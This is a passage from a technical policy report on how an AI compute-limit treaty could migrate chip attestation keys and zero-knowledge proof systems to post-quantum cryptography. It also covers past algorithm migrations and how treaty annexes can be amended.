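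Other chips can get a new attestation key, but their boot code will always accept the old signatures. How much harm forged firmware can do after the break date depends on how the chip makes its keys. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* says that the BlueField-3 network processor puts hashes of its firmware in its last two certificates, following the same general scheme as Caliptra. If a chip of this type derives its post-quantum key from its firmware hashes, forged firmware will get a different key, and the inspecting state will not find that key in its register.

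AMD's attestation keys depend on the firmware's patch level instead of a hash of the firmware. In principle, forged firmware labeled with the same patch level would get the same key and could sign whatever the host wanted. A new attestation key therefore gives little protection once the boot signature can be forged, so the states should retire such chips before that happens.

If a chip mixes the firmware's hash into its attestation key, even a genuine update changes the key, so the inspecting state has to register the chip again each time. The two states should therefore combine updates and install them perhaps once a year, except in an emergency.

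The remaining chips cannot get a new attestation key. The inspecting state can accept their reports until an agreed cutoff date, after which the host has to replace the chips or switch them off. Keeping them longer would mean relying on power meters and on inspectors who rerun sampled jobs. Where the root of trust is a separate part, as on the GB200 switch tray, replacing that part or its board may be enough.

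Hurst advises buyers to ask vendors how they would change the algorithm that a device uses to check its firmware. If the vendor would have to replace the board, the buyer can still choose another product. A treaty could require vendors to demonstrate the change on a working chip before either state buys the model.

### Enrolling the new key

The inspecting state needs to know that a new key belongs to a real chip and not to a computer in the host's basement. If the old key is still secure, it can vouch for the new one:

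1. The host installs the new firmware, and the chip makes a new key pair.
2. The inspecting state sends a random number.
3. The chip signs the random number, its serial number and the new public key, first with the old key and then with the new one.
4. The inspecting state checks both signatures, registers the new key and files the signed statement in that day's hash tree to prove its date.
5. From then on, it rejects reports that the chip signs with the old key.

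The old signature identifies the chip, and the new one shows that the sender has the new private key.

A chip's old key can safely sign a statement vouching for its new key only before the break date. Suppose the host can forge P-384 signatures in 2036. It can make an ML-DSA key on an ordinary computer, forge the chip's P-384 signature on the statement, and send both to the inspecting state, which then registers a key that the host controls. Every later report signed with that key will pass the post-quantum check, so the host can keep forging reports after the migration.

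CHIPS Alliance gives similar advice for a related problem, in which a thief steals a chip's factory secret before delivery. Caliptra has two 16-byte slots of one-time fuses that the owner can fill with fresh random data, which gives the chip a new identity that the thief cannot compute. The factory key signs the new identity, but CHIPS Alliance warns owners not to rely on that signature alone. Once an owner has registered the new identity, it should not accept another one based on the factory key's signature unless the chip goes through enrollment again.

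The slots would also help a state that distrusts the chipmaker, because the maker does not know the fresh data. But each slot can be filled only once, so if the host fills both when it installs the chip, none remains for an emergency ten years later.

An inspector has to be present if the old scheme has failed or is under serious suspicion, as P-256 has been since December 2026. The inspector disconnects the server from the network, so that no other computer can answer for the chip, and restarts it with their own copy of the approved firmware. This removes any forged firmware in which the host has planted a copy of the key. The inspector then sends a random number directly to the chip and records the public key the chip answers with. If the chip's maker could recompute its key, the inspector should also watch the host add fresh random data.

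### How a migration goes wrong

In a downgrade attack, the host makes the inspecting state fall back on the old algorithm. SPDM begins with the two sides negotiating which algorithms to use. A host that controls the connection can answer that the chip supports only P-384, then forge a P-384 signature. The chip's signature covers the negotiation, but that doesn't help if the host can forge the signature. To the inspecting state, a chip that has enrolled an ML-DSA key appears to go back to P-384. The state's register should therefore list the required algorithm for each chip, and its software should reject any other, even if the negotiation selects it.

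An old root certificate can also be left on a computer by accident, and a forger needs only one. The certificates would take decades to expire, and a leftover one causes no visible trouble until a forgery arrives, so the inspecting state has to look for it. It can send every computer that checks reports a report from a retired chip, validly signed under the old root. Any computer that accepts the report still trusts that root.

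Some chips will probably be late in moving to new keys. The US government told its agencies to sign their internet domain records by December 2009, and Hurst notes that NIST can still find unsigned federal domains nearly 17 years later.

Stateful signatures such as LMS can fail if the signer loses count of which one-time keys it has used. The recommended design uses LMS only for software updates, so the counter is kept in the hardware module that signs the updates, not on the chips. NIST's rules forbid copying an LMS private key out of its module, which prevents two copies from using the same one-time key. But if a fire destroyed the only module, a million chips could receive no more updates. The two states should therefore set up several modules in different places, each with its own section of the key tree.

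If a chip signs reports with LMS, each signature openly includes the number of the one-time key it used. A search of the archive can find two different reports that one chip signed using the same key number. A match means the chip's counter went backward, so the inspecting state should revoke the key and enroll a new one in person. The search will miss a second signature that the host withholds.

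Failed updates are the most ordinary problem. Afterward, a chip may not restart, or it may send a hash that the inspecting state does not recognize. Genuine chips can fail their checks even when nobody has tampered with them. On some Hopper GPUs, engineers permanently disabled faulty memory channels by burning fuses. This changed the measurements in the GPUs' reports, and NVIDIA had to explain that drivers older than version r550.127.05 would reject them.

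If 1% of a million chips failed an update, 10,000 would stop sending acceptable reports, as many as in the hypothetical data center described earlier, which needs about four months to reach the treaty's limit. A host could therefore report false failures to hide a forbidden training run. It should have to switch off every failed chip within a few days and keep it under seal until an inspector has tested it. The host should also update a few hundred chips first, so that most mistakes appear before they affect the whole fleet.

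### A fleet of one million chips

All figures in this example are assumptions. At the end of 2029, a host has one million AI chips, all with P-384 attestation keys, after installing 200,000 in each of the previous five years. Every chip installed from 2030 on has a post-quantum key and a post-quantum boot check.

If each chip serves for five years, the host retires the 2025 chips during 2030 and the 2029 chips during 2034. If a treaty limits new chips from 2030, the host may keep each chip for ten years, which would delay the first retirements until 2035.

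| End of year | Old chips left, five-year life | Old chips left, ten-year life |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 2030 | 800,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 2032 | 400,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 2034 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| 2036 | 0 | 600,000 |
| 2038 | 0 | 200,000 |
| 2039 | 0 | 0 |

Without updates, the last old key retires in 2034 with a five-year life and in 2039 with a ten-year life. If someone broke P-384 at the start of 2035, the host with the five-year cycle would have no vulnerable keys left, while the one with the ten-year cycle would still have a million.

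Suppose that in every year's batch, 30% of the chips are fully updatable, 50% can get a new attestation key but have a fixed boot check, and 20% cannot get a new key. Suppose also that the states finish enrolling new keys by the end of 2031.

| Policy | Last old attestation key retires, five-year life | Last old attestation key retires, ten-year life |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 2034 | 2039 |
| New keys for all chips that can take them | 2034 | 2039 |
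| The same, with early replacement of the other chips | 2031 | 2031 |

Updating 80% of the chips reduces the number at risk but does not change the final date, because the rest keep their old keys until they retire. At the end of 2031, 120,000 old attestation keys remain if chips last five years, and 200,000 if they last ten. Even 120,000 chips could reach the treaty's limit in about ten days, so the states need to replace the chips that cannot be updated.

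A strict limit on new chips would make it harder for the host to replace those 200,000 chips, so the treaty should exempt one-for-one replacements, provided an inspector watches the old chips being destroyed. At $30,000 each, the replacements would cost $6 billion. The chips with fixed boot checks would still be in service until 2034 or 2039, so the states would have to retire those chips early too if the old boot signatures came under suspicion.

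The old keys can authenticate the new ones only if P-384 is still secure in 2030 and 2031. If it isn't, inspectors have to enroll the 800,000 updatable chips in person. At eight chips per server and 20 minutes per server, that takes about 33,000 hours. A team of 25 inspectors, each working 1,500 hours a year, would need about 11 months.

If P-384 is only under mild suspicion, the states could enroll the chips remotely and have inspectors test a random sample. Suppose the host had registered false keys for 10,000 of the 800,000 chips. A sample of 300 would have about a 98% chance of including at least one of them. If the host had faked only 1,000 keys, the inspectors would need to test about 2,400 chips for a 95% chance of finding one. But 1,000 chips of the speed assumed earlier would take more than three years to reach the limit, so the inspectors would have time to test more samples.

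## Replacing the proof systems

A chip with a new key can keep reporting after its old signature scheme fails, but the system the host uses to prove compliance needs its own replacement. Many of the smallest proofs rely on elliptic-curve cryptography, and a host that breaks it can forge proofs of false claims.

### What a proof of compliance can show

Ideally, a proof would show that a committed model came from a training run of fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Sanjam Garg and colleagues built the first practical proofs of training in 2023, for very simple models. Such a proof shows that a declared learning procedure, run on a committed dataset, produces the committed model. The inspecting state can work out the number of operations from the procedure without seeing the data or the weights. But the proof covers only models that the host declares, so if the host trained another one in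 secret, only the chips' reports or physical checks could reveal the undeclared operations.

In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose testing the finished model instead. The host commits to the weights, the inspecting state then picks test questions, and the host proves how well the committed model did on them. Because the commitment comes first, the host can't tune the model to the questions. Proving the test results takes far less computation than proving the training, but it doesn't show how many operations the training took. A host that wanted its model to look weak could also train it to do badly on likely tests.

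### How a short proof works

Suppose the host wants to prove that it did two multiplications correctly, 2 × 3 = 6 and 4 × 5 = 20. It finds a polynomial for each column of numbers, using *x* = 1 for the first multiplication and *x* = 2 for the second:

*A*(*x*) = 2*x*, which gives 2 and 4
*B*(*x*) = 2*x* + 1, which gives 3 and 5
*C*(*x*) = 14*x* − 8, which gives 6 and 20

If both multiplications are right, *A* × *B* − *C* is zero at *x* = 1 and *x* = 2, so it must be a multiple of (*x* − 1)(*x* − 2). Here it equals 4(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2). The host commits to the three polynomials and the multiplier 4. The inspecting state then picks a random number, say 10, and asks for the values of *A*, *B* and *C* at *x* = 10. The host answers 20, 21 and 132. The inspecting state accepts because 20 × 21 − 132 and 4 × 9 × 8 both equal 288.

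If the host had claimed that 4 × 5 = 21, no multiplier would work. The two sides would be different polynomials of degree 2 or less, which can agree at no more than two points. With 2<sup>128</sup> possible random numbers, the host would almost certainly fail. For a million multiplications, the two sides could agree at about two million points, so a cheating host would still have only one chance in 2<sup>107</sup> of passing.

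In practice, the host's computer gets the random number by hashing the commitments, which is called the Fiat–Shamir method, so the two states don't have to exchange messages. The host also adds random terms to the polynomials so that no one can learn secrets from the revealed values. The main families of proof systems differ mostly in how the host commits to its polynomials.

### Pairing-based proofs and the setup secret

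KZG, a widely used commitment scheme, starts with a secret number *s*. The people who set up the system publish points on an elliptic curve that encode *s*, *s*<sup>2</sup> and so on, then destroy *s*. Anyone can use these points to compute the commitment to any polynomial *P*, which is an encoded *P*(*s*). A pairing, an operation that exists only on special curves, lets a checker test one multiplication of encoded numbers without decoding them.

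In a small example of what goes wrong, the scheme encodes each number *n* as 2<sup>*n*</sup> mod 23, the remainder when 2<sup>*n*</sup> is divided by 23. These remainders repeat every 11 steps, so the exponents follow arithmetic mod 11. The setup uses *s* = 7 and publishes 2<sup>7</sup> mod 23 = 13. The host can then commit to *P*(*x*) = 3*x* + 4 without knowing *s*, by computing 13<sup>3</sup> × 2<sup>4</sup> mod 23 = 8.

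To prove that *P*(2) = 10, the host divides *P*(*x*) − 10 by *x* − 2, gets 3, and sends 3 in encoded form. The checker tests whether

(*s* − 2) × quotient = *P*(*s*) − 10.

Both sides leave a remainder of 4, so the proof passes. An honest host could not prove that *P*(2) = 5, because *P*(*x*) − 5 does not divide evenly by *x* − 2. But an attacker who can take discrete logarithms recovers *s* = 7 from the published 13. The attacker then needs only a number *q* for which 5*q* and *P*(7) − 5 leave the same remainder, and *q* = 4 works, so the false claim passes the same check.

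Groth16, the best-known pairing-based proof system, fails even more easily. Its proofs consist of three curve points, 192 bytes on a common curve, that encode numbers *a*, *b* and *c*. The checker tests whether

*ab* = *αβ* + *γℓ* + *δc*,

where *ℓ* encodes the public statement and the Greek letters are setup secrets. As the security firm zkSecurity explains, anyone who keeps those secrets can forge proofs. A forger can copy the published points for *α* and *β* as *a* and *b*, which cancels the first term, and set *c* = −(*γ*/*δ*)*ℓ*. The ratio *γ*/*δ* is one discrete logarithm between two published points. After computing it once, the forger can prove any statement in that setup almost instantly.

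Babbush and colleagues call this an on-setup attack. The attacker needs a quantum computer only once and can then make every forgery on an ordinary computer. In the archive example, a machine that takes 10 days to break a key would be as useful to a cheating host as one that takes nine minutes. They expect the first code-breaking machines to be able to attack BLS12-381, a common pairing curve, even though its 381-bit coordinates require more memory to attack than those of a 256-bit curve.

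Two rival states could run the setup together so that neither learns the secret unless they collude. This protects them from each other only until the break date, because the attack recovers the secret from the published points. The NSA's December advisory also lists pairing-based schemes as examples of algorithms to look for, so a new treaty has little reason to adopt them.

*Intermundium-DL* (2025) shows that some older signature schemes, including Okamoto's, keep their full security against an adversary that can compute only a few discrete logarithms and uses them to attack the public parameters. But each user of those schemes has a separate key, whereas every Groth16 proof in a given setup depends on the same few secrets.

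### Hash-based proofs

STARKs, the main family of hash-based proof systems, have no setup secret. The host evaluates each polynomial at many more points than are needed to determine it, producing a table of values called a Reed–Solomon encoding. It then builds a hash tree from the table and sends the root as its commitment. The checker opens random entries to test whether the whole table is close to the values of a low-degree polynomial.

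A bad table is easier to catch if it has many wrong entries. If half the entries disagree with every allowed polynomial, each random query has a 50% chance of finding a wrong entry, and 128 queries all miss with probability 2<sup>−128</sup>. A system that only has to catch very bad tables needs fewer queries and has shorter proofs. The table below assumes that the host computes four times as many values as necessary, and it counts only the error from the queries.

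| Assumed distance | Wrong entries in a bad table | Queries for 2<sup>−128</sup> | Queries for 2<sup>−256</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique decoding, proved | 37.5% | 189 | 378 |
| Johnson radius, proved | 50% | 128 | 256 |
| Capacity, long conjectured | 75% | 64 | 128 |

The checker combines the tables with random multipliers and tests the combination instead of each table separately. The host could therefore cheat if a bad table often produced a good combination. A proximity gap guarantees that this almost never happens. Mathematicians had proved such gaps up to the Johnson radius, but zkSecurity's *Proximity Gaps* notes that many projects assumed the unproved range beyond it was safe too, because that made their systems faster.

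In late 2025, *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (Crites and Stewart, 2025) disproved the conjectures that proximity gaps hold all the way to capacity. *Failure of proximity gaps close to capacity* (Krachun, Kazanin and Haböck, 2026) gave a simpler counterexample for the kind of prime-number arithmetic that many real systems use. The Ethereum Foundation, whose cryptocurrency network relies on such proofs, offered a prize for settling the remaining questions, which *Open Problems in List Decoding and Correlated Agreement* (Arnon, Boneh and Fenzi, 2026) sets out.

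AI helped answer them within months. An entrant to the public contest proved a result for one particular code with 29.293% wrong entries, just beyond the Johnson radius of 29.289%. Brakensiek, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied that proof and, with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, extended its idea almost to capacity in *Algorithmic List Decoding of Reed-Solomon Codes up to Capacity*. Their result limits how many polynomials can lie near a table. Jeronimo (2026) then proved the proximity gaps themselves in *Algorithmic List Decoding at Capacity and Optimal Proximity Gaps for Reed-Solomon Codes*. Harsha, Kumar and Saptharishi (2026), who wrote a simpler account in *Reed-Solomon Codes at Capacity*, report that they needed several long conversations with Claude to understand the two papers.

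The positive and negative results are compatible. Krachun and colleagues' counterexample moves closer to capacity as the table grows, while Jeronimo proves that gaps hold at any fixed distance from capacity if the table and the set of possible random numbers are large enough. The theorem doesn't give practical values for "large enough", and it covers only prime-number arithmetic. For the binary arithmetic that some fast systems use, other researchers have ruled out a general guarantee of this kind.

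A treaty should therefore stay within the Johnson radius, where the proofs apply to both kinds of arithmetic. Even there, the guarantee weakens as tables get longer. *Affine Combiners for Reed-Solomon Proximity Gaps* (Chiesa, Weissenberg and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this can lower security by 20 to 30 bits. The paper reduces the loss by choosing the random multipliers differently. For a table of about a million entries and 128-bit arithmetic, the chance of a misleading combination falls from 2<sup>−108</sup> to about 2<sup>−122</sup>.

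Hash-based proofs also have to resist a host with a quantum computer. Because the random numbers come from a hash, a host can try many slightly different false proofs until it gets lucky numbers. If each attempt has one chance in 2<sup>128</sup>, Grover's algorithm would find a lucky one in about 2<sup>64</sup> steps. Babbush and colleagues point out, in discussing Bitcoin mining, that error correction uses up most of Grover's advantage and that the algorithm is hard to spread over many machines. Aiming for a chance of 2<sup>−256</sup> per attempt is therefore cautious, but it adds little overhead. It also requires drawing the random numbers from a larger range, because more queries can't reduce the chance of a lucky combination.

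Alessandro Chiesa, Peter Manohar and Nicholas Spooner proved in 2019 that suitable hash-based proofs stay secure even if the attacker can put the hash function's inputs into quantum superposition. Their proof assumes that the hash function is perfectly random, which no real hash function is. Many systems also use newer hash functions, such as Poseidon, that make proving faster but have had much less scrutiny than SHA-2 or SHA-3. A treaty should use SHA-3, even though this makes proving slower.

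With 256 queries, a million-entry table and 64-byte hashes, the paths through one hash tree take up about 328 KB. A full proof involves several trees and might reach 2 MB. One such proof a day for 25 years would take up only 18 GB.

### Lattice-based proofs

A lattice-based commitment multiplies a list of small numbers by a public grid of random ones. If the grid has the single row 5, 8, 3 and we keep remainders after division by 13, the list 1, 0, 1 gives 8. The list 0, 1, 0 also gives 8, so the host could switch one list for the other. With thousands of columns and many rows, nobody knows how to find two different lists of small numbers that give the same result. Finding them is called the short integer solution problem, which is closely related to learning with errors.

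These commitments can be added together, so a host can fold many steps of a computation into one before proving it. The proofs are also small. LaBRADOR, which Ward Beullens and Gregor Seiler published in 2023, produces a proof of about 58 KB for roughly a million equations.

In a lattice-based proof, the host has to prove that its numbers are small, because it could easily switch large ones. Efficient designs also rely on structured lattices, so improvements to the quantum attack of November 2026 could weaken them. If the treaty's signatures use ML-DSA, which is also lattice-based, a single breakthrough could let a host forge both the reports and the proofs. Lattice-based proofs are therefore better as a second layer than as the only one.

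### What stays secret after a break

A proof system that loses soundness can still hide the private inputs. In Groth16, anyone who knows the setup secrets can make a convincing proof without knowing those inputs, and it looks exactly like a genuine one. A genuine proof therefore reveals nothing about the inputs, even to an attacker with unlimited computing power. Once the system is broken, old Groth16 proofs are no longer evidence unless someone timestamped them before the break, but they still hide the host's data.

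Pedersen commitments, which Liang and colleagues use, behave the same way. The host commits to *m* by encoding *m* + *hr*, where *r* is random and nobody is supposed to know *h*. Suppose *h* = 3, *m* = 4 and *r* = 5, again with remainders after division by 11. The total is 19, which leaves 8. A host that has computed *h* can claim that *m* was 1 and *r* was 6, because that total is also 19. The inspecting state learns nothing about *m* by computing *h*, because every possible *m* fits with some *r*.

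ElGamal commitments are the reverse. They also publish an encoding of *r*, so only one *m* fits. No amount of computing power lets the host change its answer, but an attacker who can take discrete logarithms can read *m*. A proof with this property remains good evidence after such an attack becomes possible, but the attacker can read whatever it was hiding.

| | Pairing-based | Hash-based | Lattice-based |
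|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness rests on | Discrete logarithms and a setup secret | A hash function and the distance between codes | Short integer solutions |
| Typical proof size | Under 1 KB | Hundreds of KB to a few MB | Tens of KB |
| After a large quantum computer | Anyone with the setup secret can forge | Sound with wider margins | Probably sound |
| Secrets in old proofs if the scheme breaks | Usually safe | Safe if the host masked and salted the values well | Depends on the design |

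Whether a lattice-based proof keeps the data secret permanently depends on how much randomness the host adds. Enough randomness hides the data from any attacker, but many designs save space by using less and relying on the difficulty of the learning with errors problem. With those designs, a breakthrough in solving lattice problems would both make the proofs unreliable as evidence and reveal the data. The treaty should therefore require proofs whose secrecy doesn't depend on a problem that someone might solve later.

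### Bugs and wrappers

A proof system's soundness can fail without any mathematical advance. In March 2026, Google's elliptic-curve team used a zero-knowledge proof to show that it had efficient attack circuits. The next month, Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) described a forged proof of a better circuit, one with no Toffoli gates. The forgery passed Google's original checking software, and nothing in its cryptography distinguished it from a genuine proof. Stronger algorithms would not have helped, because the flaw was in the software.

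Google's proof also followed a common design. It used SP1, a system that proves that ordinary programs ran correctly, and then wrapped the large hash-based proof in a Groth16 proof. The wrapper is tiny, but it is only as sound as the pairing curve it uses. An inspecting state that receives only the wrapper loses the protection of the hash-based proof inside. It should insist on receiving the inner proof, since it can easily store 2 MB a day.

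### How far proofs are from frontier training

Proofs about neural networks have improved quickly, but proving training is still not feasible. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training runs are long, often random, and far larger than a single use of a model, and that each step depends on the one before. The table uses measurements that Liang and colleagues collected, including earlier results from the training-proof systems Kaizen and ZKAudit. It also includes one measurement from *Certified but Private* (2026), which proves that small changes to an input cannot change a network's answer.

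| System | Network | What it proves | Proving time | Checking time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen, 2024 | 10.1 million parameters | One training step | 882 s | 0.13 s | 1.63 MB |
| ZKAudit, 2024 | 3.5 million parameters | One training step | 328 s | 0.006 s | 9 KB |
| zkLLMPoT, 2026 | 1.1 billion parameters | One test on 512 tokens | 53 s | 0.42 s | 18 MB |
| zkLLMPoT, 2026 | 13 billion parameters | One test on 512 tokens | 131 s | Under 0.5 s | Not given |
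| *Certified but Private* | Two layers of 20 neurons | Resistance to small changes | 23 s | 0.97 s | 3 MB |

*NanoZK* (2026) gets much smaller proofs for language models, about 6.9 KB per layer, by proving each layer separately, but only for small models.

These figures don't allow a fair comparison of the three families. zkLLMPoT relies on discrete logarithms, though not on pairings, so its proofs would stop being evidence on the break date. Published results for hash-based and lattice-based systems are mostly for general computations. The closest hash-based figure in Chiesa and colleagues is for a toy protocol, where their method shrinks the main message from 80 KiB to 68 KiB.

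Running the 13-billion-parameter model on 512 tokens takes about 1.3 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations, which the graphics card in the experiment could do in about 0.04 seconds at full speed. Proving that run took 131 seconds, about 3,000 times as long. The invented data center described earlier needs four months to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If the same ratio held, proving them would take all 10,000 chips about 1,000 years.

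Even that is optimistic, because Liang and colleagues added up separate timings for the model's main operations and left out the backward pass, the step that calculates how to adjust the weights. They also rounded the weights to whole numbers, whereas real training uses approximate decimals, which are hard to express as exact equations. Theorists have started working on this problem, for example in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (2026).

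Proving only a random sample of steps would still take years. If the training run has 100,000 steps and the host falsified 1% of them, a sample of 300 would include at least one falsified step about 95% of the time. But each step would take the whole data center nearly four days to prove, so the sample would take more than three years. Inspectors can rerun the sampled steps on trusted hardware thousands of times faster. For now, proofs are practical for adding up chip reports and for testing declared models.

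### Moving old proofs to a new system

Suppose a treaty has used Groth16 since 2030 for the daily proof that the chips' counts add up to less than the limit. The archive can preserve these proofs as it does signatures, by showing that they existed before the break date. Each day, it should put the proof, the public statement, the setup parameters and the exact checking software into that day's hash tree. A later tribunal needs the software to repeat the check and to look for bugs like the one in Google's program.

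If the tribunal suspects that the host secretly broke Groth16, it can use new proofs of the old statements to determine which of the original proofs are genuine, because the soundness of the new proofs depends only on the new system. The dates of the original proofs aren't enough to determine this.

The new proof has to be about the same data as the old one. If the host committed to its counts with Pedersen commitments, it could open them to different numbers once that scheme was broken and give a sound proof about those numbers. The host should therefore use salted SHA-512 commitments from the first day. If it didn't, it has to commit again with a hash while the old scheme is still secure, and prove that both commitments contain the same data.

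To prove a statement again, the host also needs its private inputs. For 10,000 counts a day, each with a 128-byte salt, these take up about 12 GB over 25 years. If each new proof took an hour, 50 machines could redo all 9,125 daily proofs in about eight days. Statements about models need far more storage, since a trillion parameters at two bytes each take up 2 TB, and a proof of training would also need the training data.

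Keeping these inputs partly defeats the purpose of zero-knowledge, because a spy who steals them learns everything the proofs were meant to hide. For long-lived secrets, such as daily counts from a military site, the host could split the inputs among several of its own agencies.

Alternatively, the host could make two proofs of different designs on the first day and then delete the inputs. Both proofs would have to pass, as with a hybrid signature. But the data leaks if either proof fails to hide it, so both designs should hide it even from an attacker with unlimited computing power, or come as close to that as possible.

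For the daily counts, it would be sensible to use two hash-based proofs, one using SHA-2 and the other SHA-3, with separate teams writing the software. A bug in one program or a weakness in one hash function could not then, by itself, let a false total pass. Both proofs would still depend on the same theorems about Reed–Solomon codes, which is another reason to stay within the Johnson radius. The host could delete each day's inputs once both proofs had passed and the dispute period had ended.

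## Writing algorithm changes into the treaty

New chips, keys and proof systems protect a treaty only if both states agree to adopt them, and the treaty's wording can make that agreement easy or nearly impossible. Suppose two states had signed an AI treaty in 2020 that required a P-256 signature on every chip report. By December 2026 both would have wanted to drop P-256, but a host that switched to ML-DSA would have violated the treaty.

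The states would have to amend the text and ratify the amendment at home. New START took ten months to go from signature to entry into force, and START, its 1991 predecessor, took more than three years.

### How long past migrations took

Changing an algorithm is slow even after everyone has agreed to do it. Crypto-agility is the ability to replace an algorithm throughout a system without rebuilding or stopping the system. NIST's guide to the subject, *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (Barker, Chen and colleagues, 2025), reviews several past changes and is the source for the first three rows below.

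| Change | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triple DES to AES | AES became a standard in 2001 | NIST disallowed Triple DES in 2024 | 23 years |
| Leaving SHA-1 | Researchers found a weakness in 2005 | Full exit due by the end of 2030 | 25 years |
| AES in S/MIME, a secure email standard | Optional in 2004 | Mandatory in 2010 | 6 years |
| New keys for Estonian identity cards | Warning in August 2017 | Deadline in March 2018 | 7 months |

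The longest transition periods reflect how long the last users took to switch algorithms. NIST told federal agencies in 2006 to stop relying on SHA-1 signatures by the end of 2010, but many systems still had to work with older ones that supported only SHA-1.

Researchers warned Estonia's government that the chips in about 750,000 identity cards generated RSA keys that an attacker could feasibly factor. The same chips could use elliptic curves, so cardholders could get new keys over the internet. In November 2017, the government suspended the certificates of cards that still had the old keys. Estonia could act within months because the replacement was already in the hardware and one government could order the switch. Two treaty states can also prepare their hardware in advance, but no single government can order both to switch, so they need amendment rules for making the change.

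### Requirements in the text, algorithms in an annex

Barker and colleagues describe how some standards bodies keep a protocol in one document and its list of algorithms in another, so they can update the list without changing the protocol document. Treaty drafters can do the same.

| Document | Contents | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty text | The computing limit, inspection rights, security requirements | Both states, by ratification |
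| Technical annex | Approved algorithms, a reserve for each use, switch dates | A joint commission, within weeks or months |
| Operating manual | File formats, software versions, test files | The two technical teams |

A security requirement in the treaty might read: "Each report shall carry two signatures that rest on different mathematical problems. For each signature, the best attack known to the commission shall need at least 2<sup>128</sup> operations." The number gives experts something to measure. The words "known to the commission" are necessary because a state cannot comply with a standard that depends on attacks its rival keeps secret.

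The Chemical Weapons Convention also combines a general rule with a list. Its text bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, while an annex names particular chemicals for declaration and inspection. In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a novichok nerve agent against a former Russian spy. The agent was not on the list, but the general ban still covered it. The parties expanded the list in June 2020 (Kelle 2022, *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*), but the agent that poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny two months later was a variant that was still not on the list.

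A list of approved algorithms excludes anything new, but an algorithm can stay on it after someone has learned to break it. The general requirement gives the other state grounds to object before the commission updates the list.

Migration deadlines also belong in the annex. Otto reports that a 2026 executive order brought the US government's deadline for post-quantum migration forward by about five years. If a treaty had fixed the old date in its text, both states would have had to ratify the new one.

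### What earlier treaties did

Under Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, an ordinary amendment fails if even one party votes against it. Changing the list of chemicals is easier. The Executive Council has 90 days to make a recommendation, and if it favors the change, the parties have another 90 days to object. If none does, the change normally takes effect 180 days later, about a year after the proposal. A single objection sends the proposal to the next conference of all the parties, which can approve it by a two-thirds vote if it cannot reach consensus.

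This procedure does not cover the rules on challenge inspections, which one party can demand at short notice on another's territory. An AI treaty should likewise bar its technical commission from changing inspection rights or the computing limit.

The parties first used the procedure to change the list after the Salisbury attack. The dates below come from Kelle and from *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), a decision by the OPCW, which runs the treaty.

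| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 March 2018 | Attack in Salisbury |
| 16 October 2018 | The United States, Canada and the Netherlands propose adding two families of nerve agents |
| 14 January 2019 | The Executive Council recommends the change |
| 9 April 2019 | Russia objects |
| 27 November 2019 | The conference adopts the change together with a modified Russian proposal |
| June 2020 | The new list takes effect |

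The change took 20 months from the formal proposal, about eight months longer than it would have without the objection. That would be too slow for replacing a broken signature scheme. But the procedure still produced an agreement, even though Britain had blamed Russia, one of the parties, for the attack.

The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* describes how US and Russian treaties restricted the encryption of telemetry, the data that a missile broadcasts during a test flight. Each change to these rules required a new treaty. SALT II, signed in 1979, banned hiding telemetry when that would impede verification, but let each country decide what it could encrypt. START banned encryption on almost all test flights. Russia resisted keeping that rule in New START, so the two sides agreed to share telemetry from at most five launches a year and could encrypt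 the rest.

Technical details were easier to change. START allowed a party to stop using magnetic tape and left any resulting rule changes to the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Provision of Tapes and Data Associated with the Analysis of Telemetric Information*. The commission added an annex to one of START's protocols in October 1992, two years before the treaty took effect.

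New START's telemetry annex required a party that wanted to record data in a new format to demonstrate the format or supply a test recording, normally at least 60 days before the year in which it would use the format. An AI treaty could similarly require test reports before chips adopt a new signature algorithm.

The nuclear test ban treaty of 1996 has not entered into force, but its monitoring stations already send signed data. Draelos recommended public-key signatures for them in *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996). By 2014 the stations were using elliptic-curve signatures with SHA-2, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014). Replacing those signatures would involve many people and suppliers. An April 2026 course by the CTBTO, which runs the stations, covered certificates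 for five models of recording equipment from three manufacturers.

Sandia also designs electronic seals for nuclear inspections like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Coram, Hymel and colleagues describe four generations of these devices in *Key Management Strategies for Safeguards Authentication and Encryption*. The earliest devices used secret keys that the inspectors also held and had to load by hand, because public-key calculations would have drained the battery. Later devices made their own signing keys, which the inspectors' equipment certified so that a plant operator could not substitute its own. The newest design could also establish new encryption keys at any time. Sandia planned to bring all its monitoring devices up to that level by the end of 2016.

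Among these precedents, the cryptography clearly changed only in Sandia's devices. Coram and colleagues do not date the first generation, so how long the change took is unknown. They also describe a laboratory's designs, which the IAEA may or may not have installed. The test ban documents record the choice of an algorithm but no later replacement. The telemetry rules governed whether a party could encrypt and left the choice of algorithm to that party. None of these cases shows two rivals replacing a broken algorithm under a treaty, so the parties to an AI treaty would have no tested procedure to follow.

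### Who may propose a change, and on what evidence

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, only a state can formally propose a change to the list of banned chemicals. In April 2018 some governments asked the OPCW's staff to draft one, apparently unaware of this rule, and six months passed before any state made a proposal. An AI treaty should let either state or an expert panel propose algorithm changes.

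The panel also needs the power to investigate. The OPCW's scientific advisers considered novichoks in 2011 but had no information they could verify, and the list of controlled chemicals did not change until after people had been poisoned. An AI treaty's panel should commission its own attempts to break the approved algorithms.

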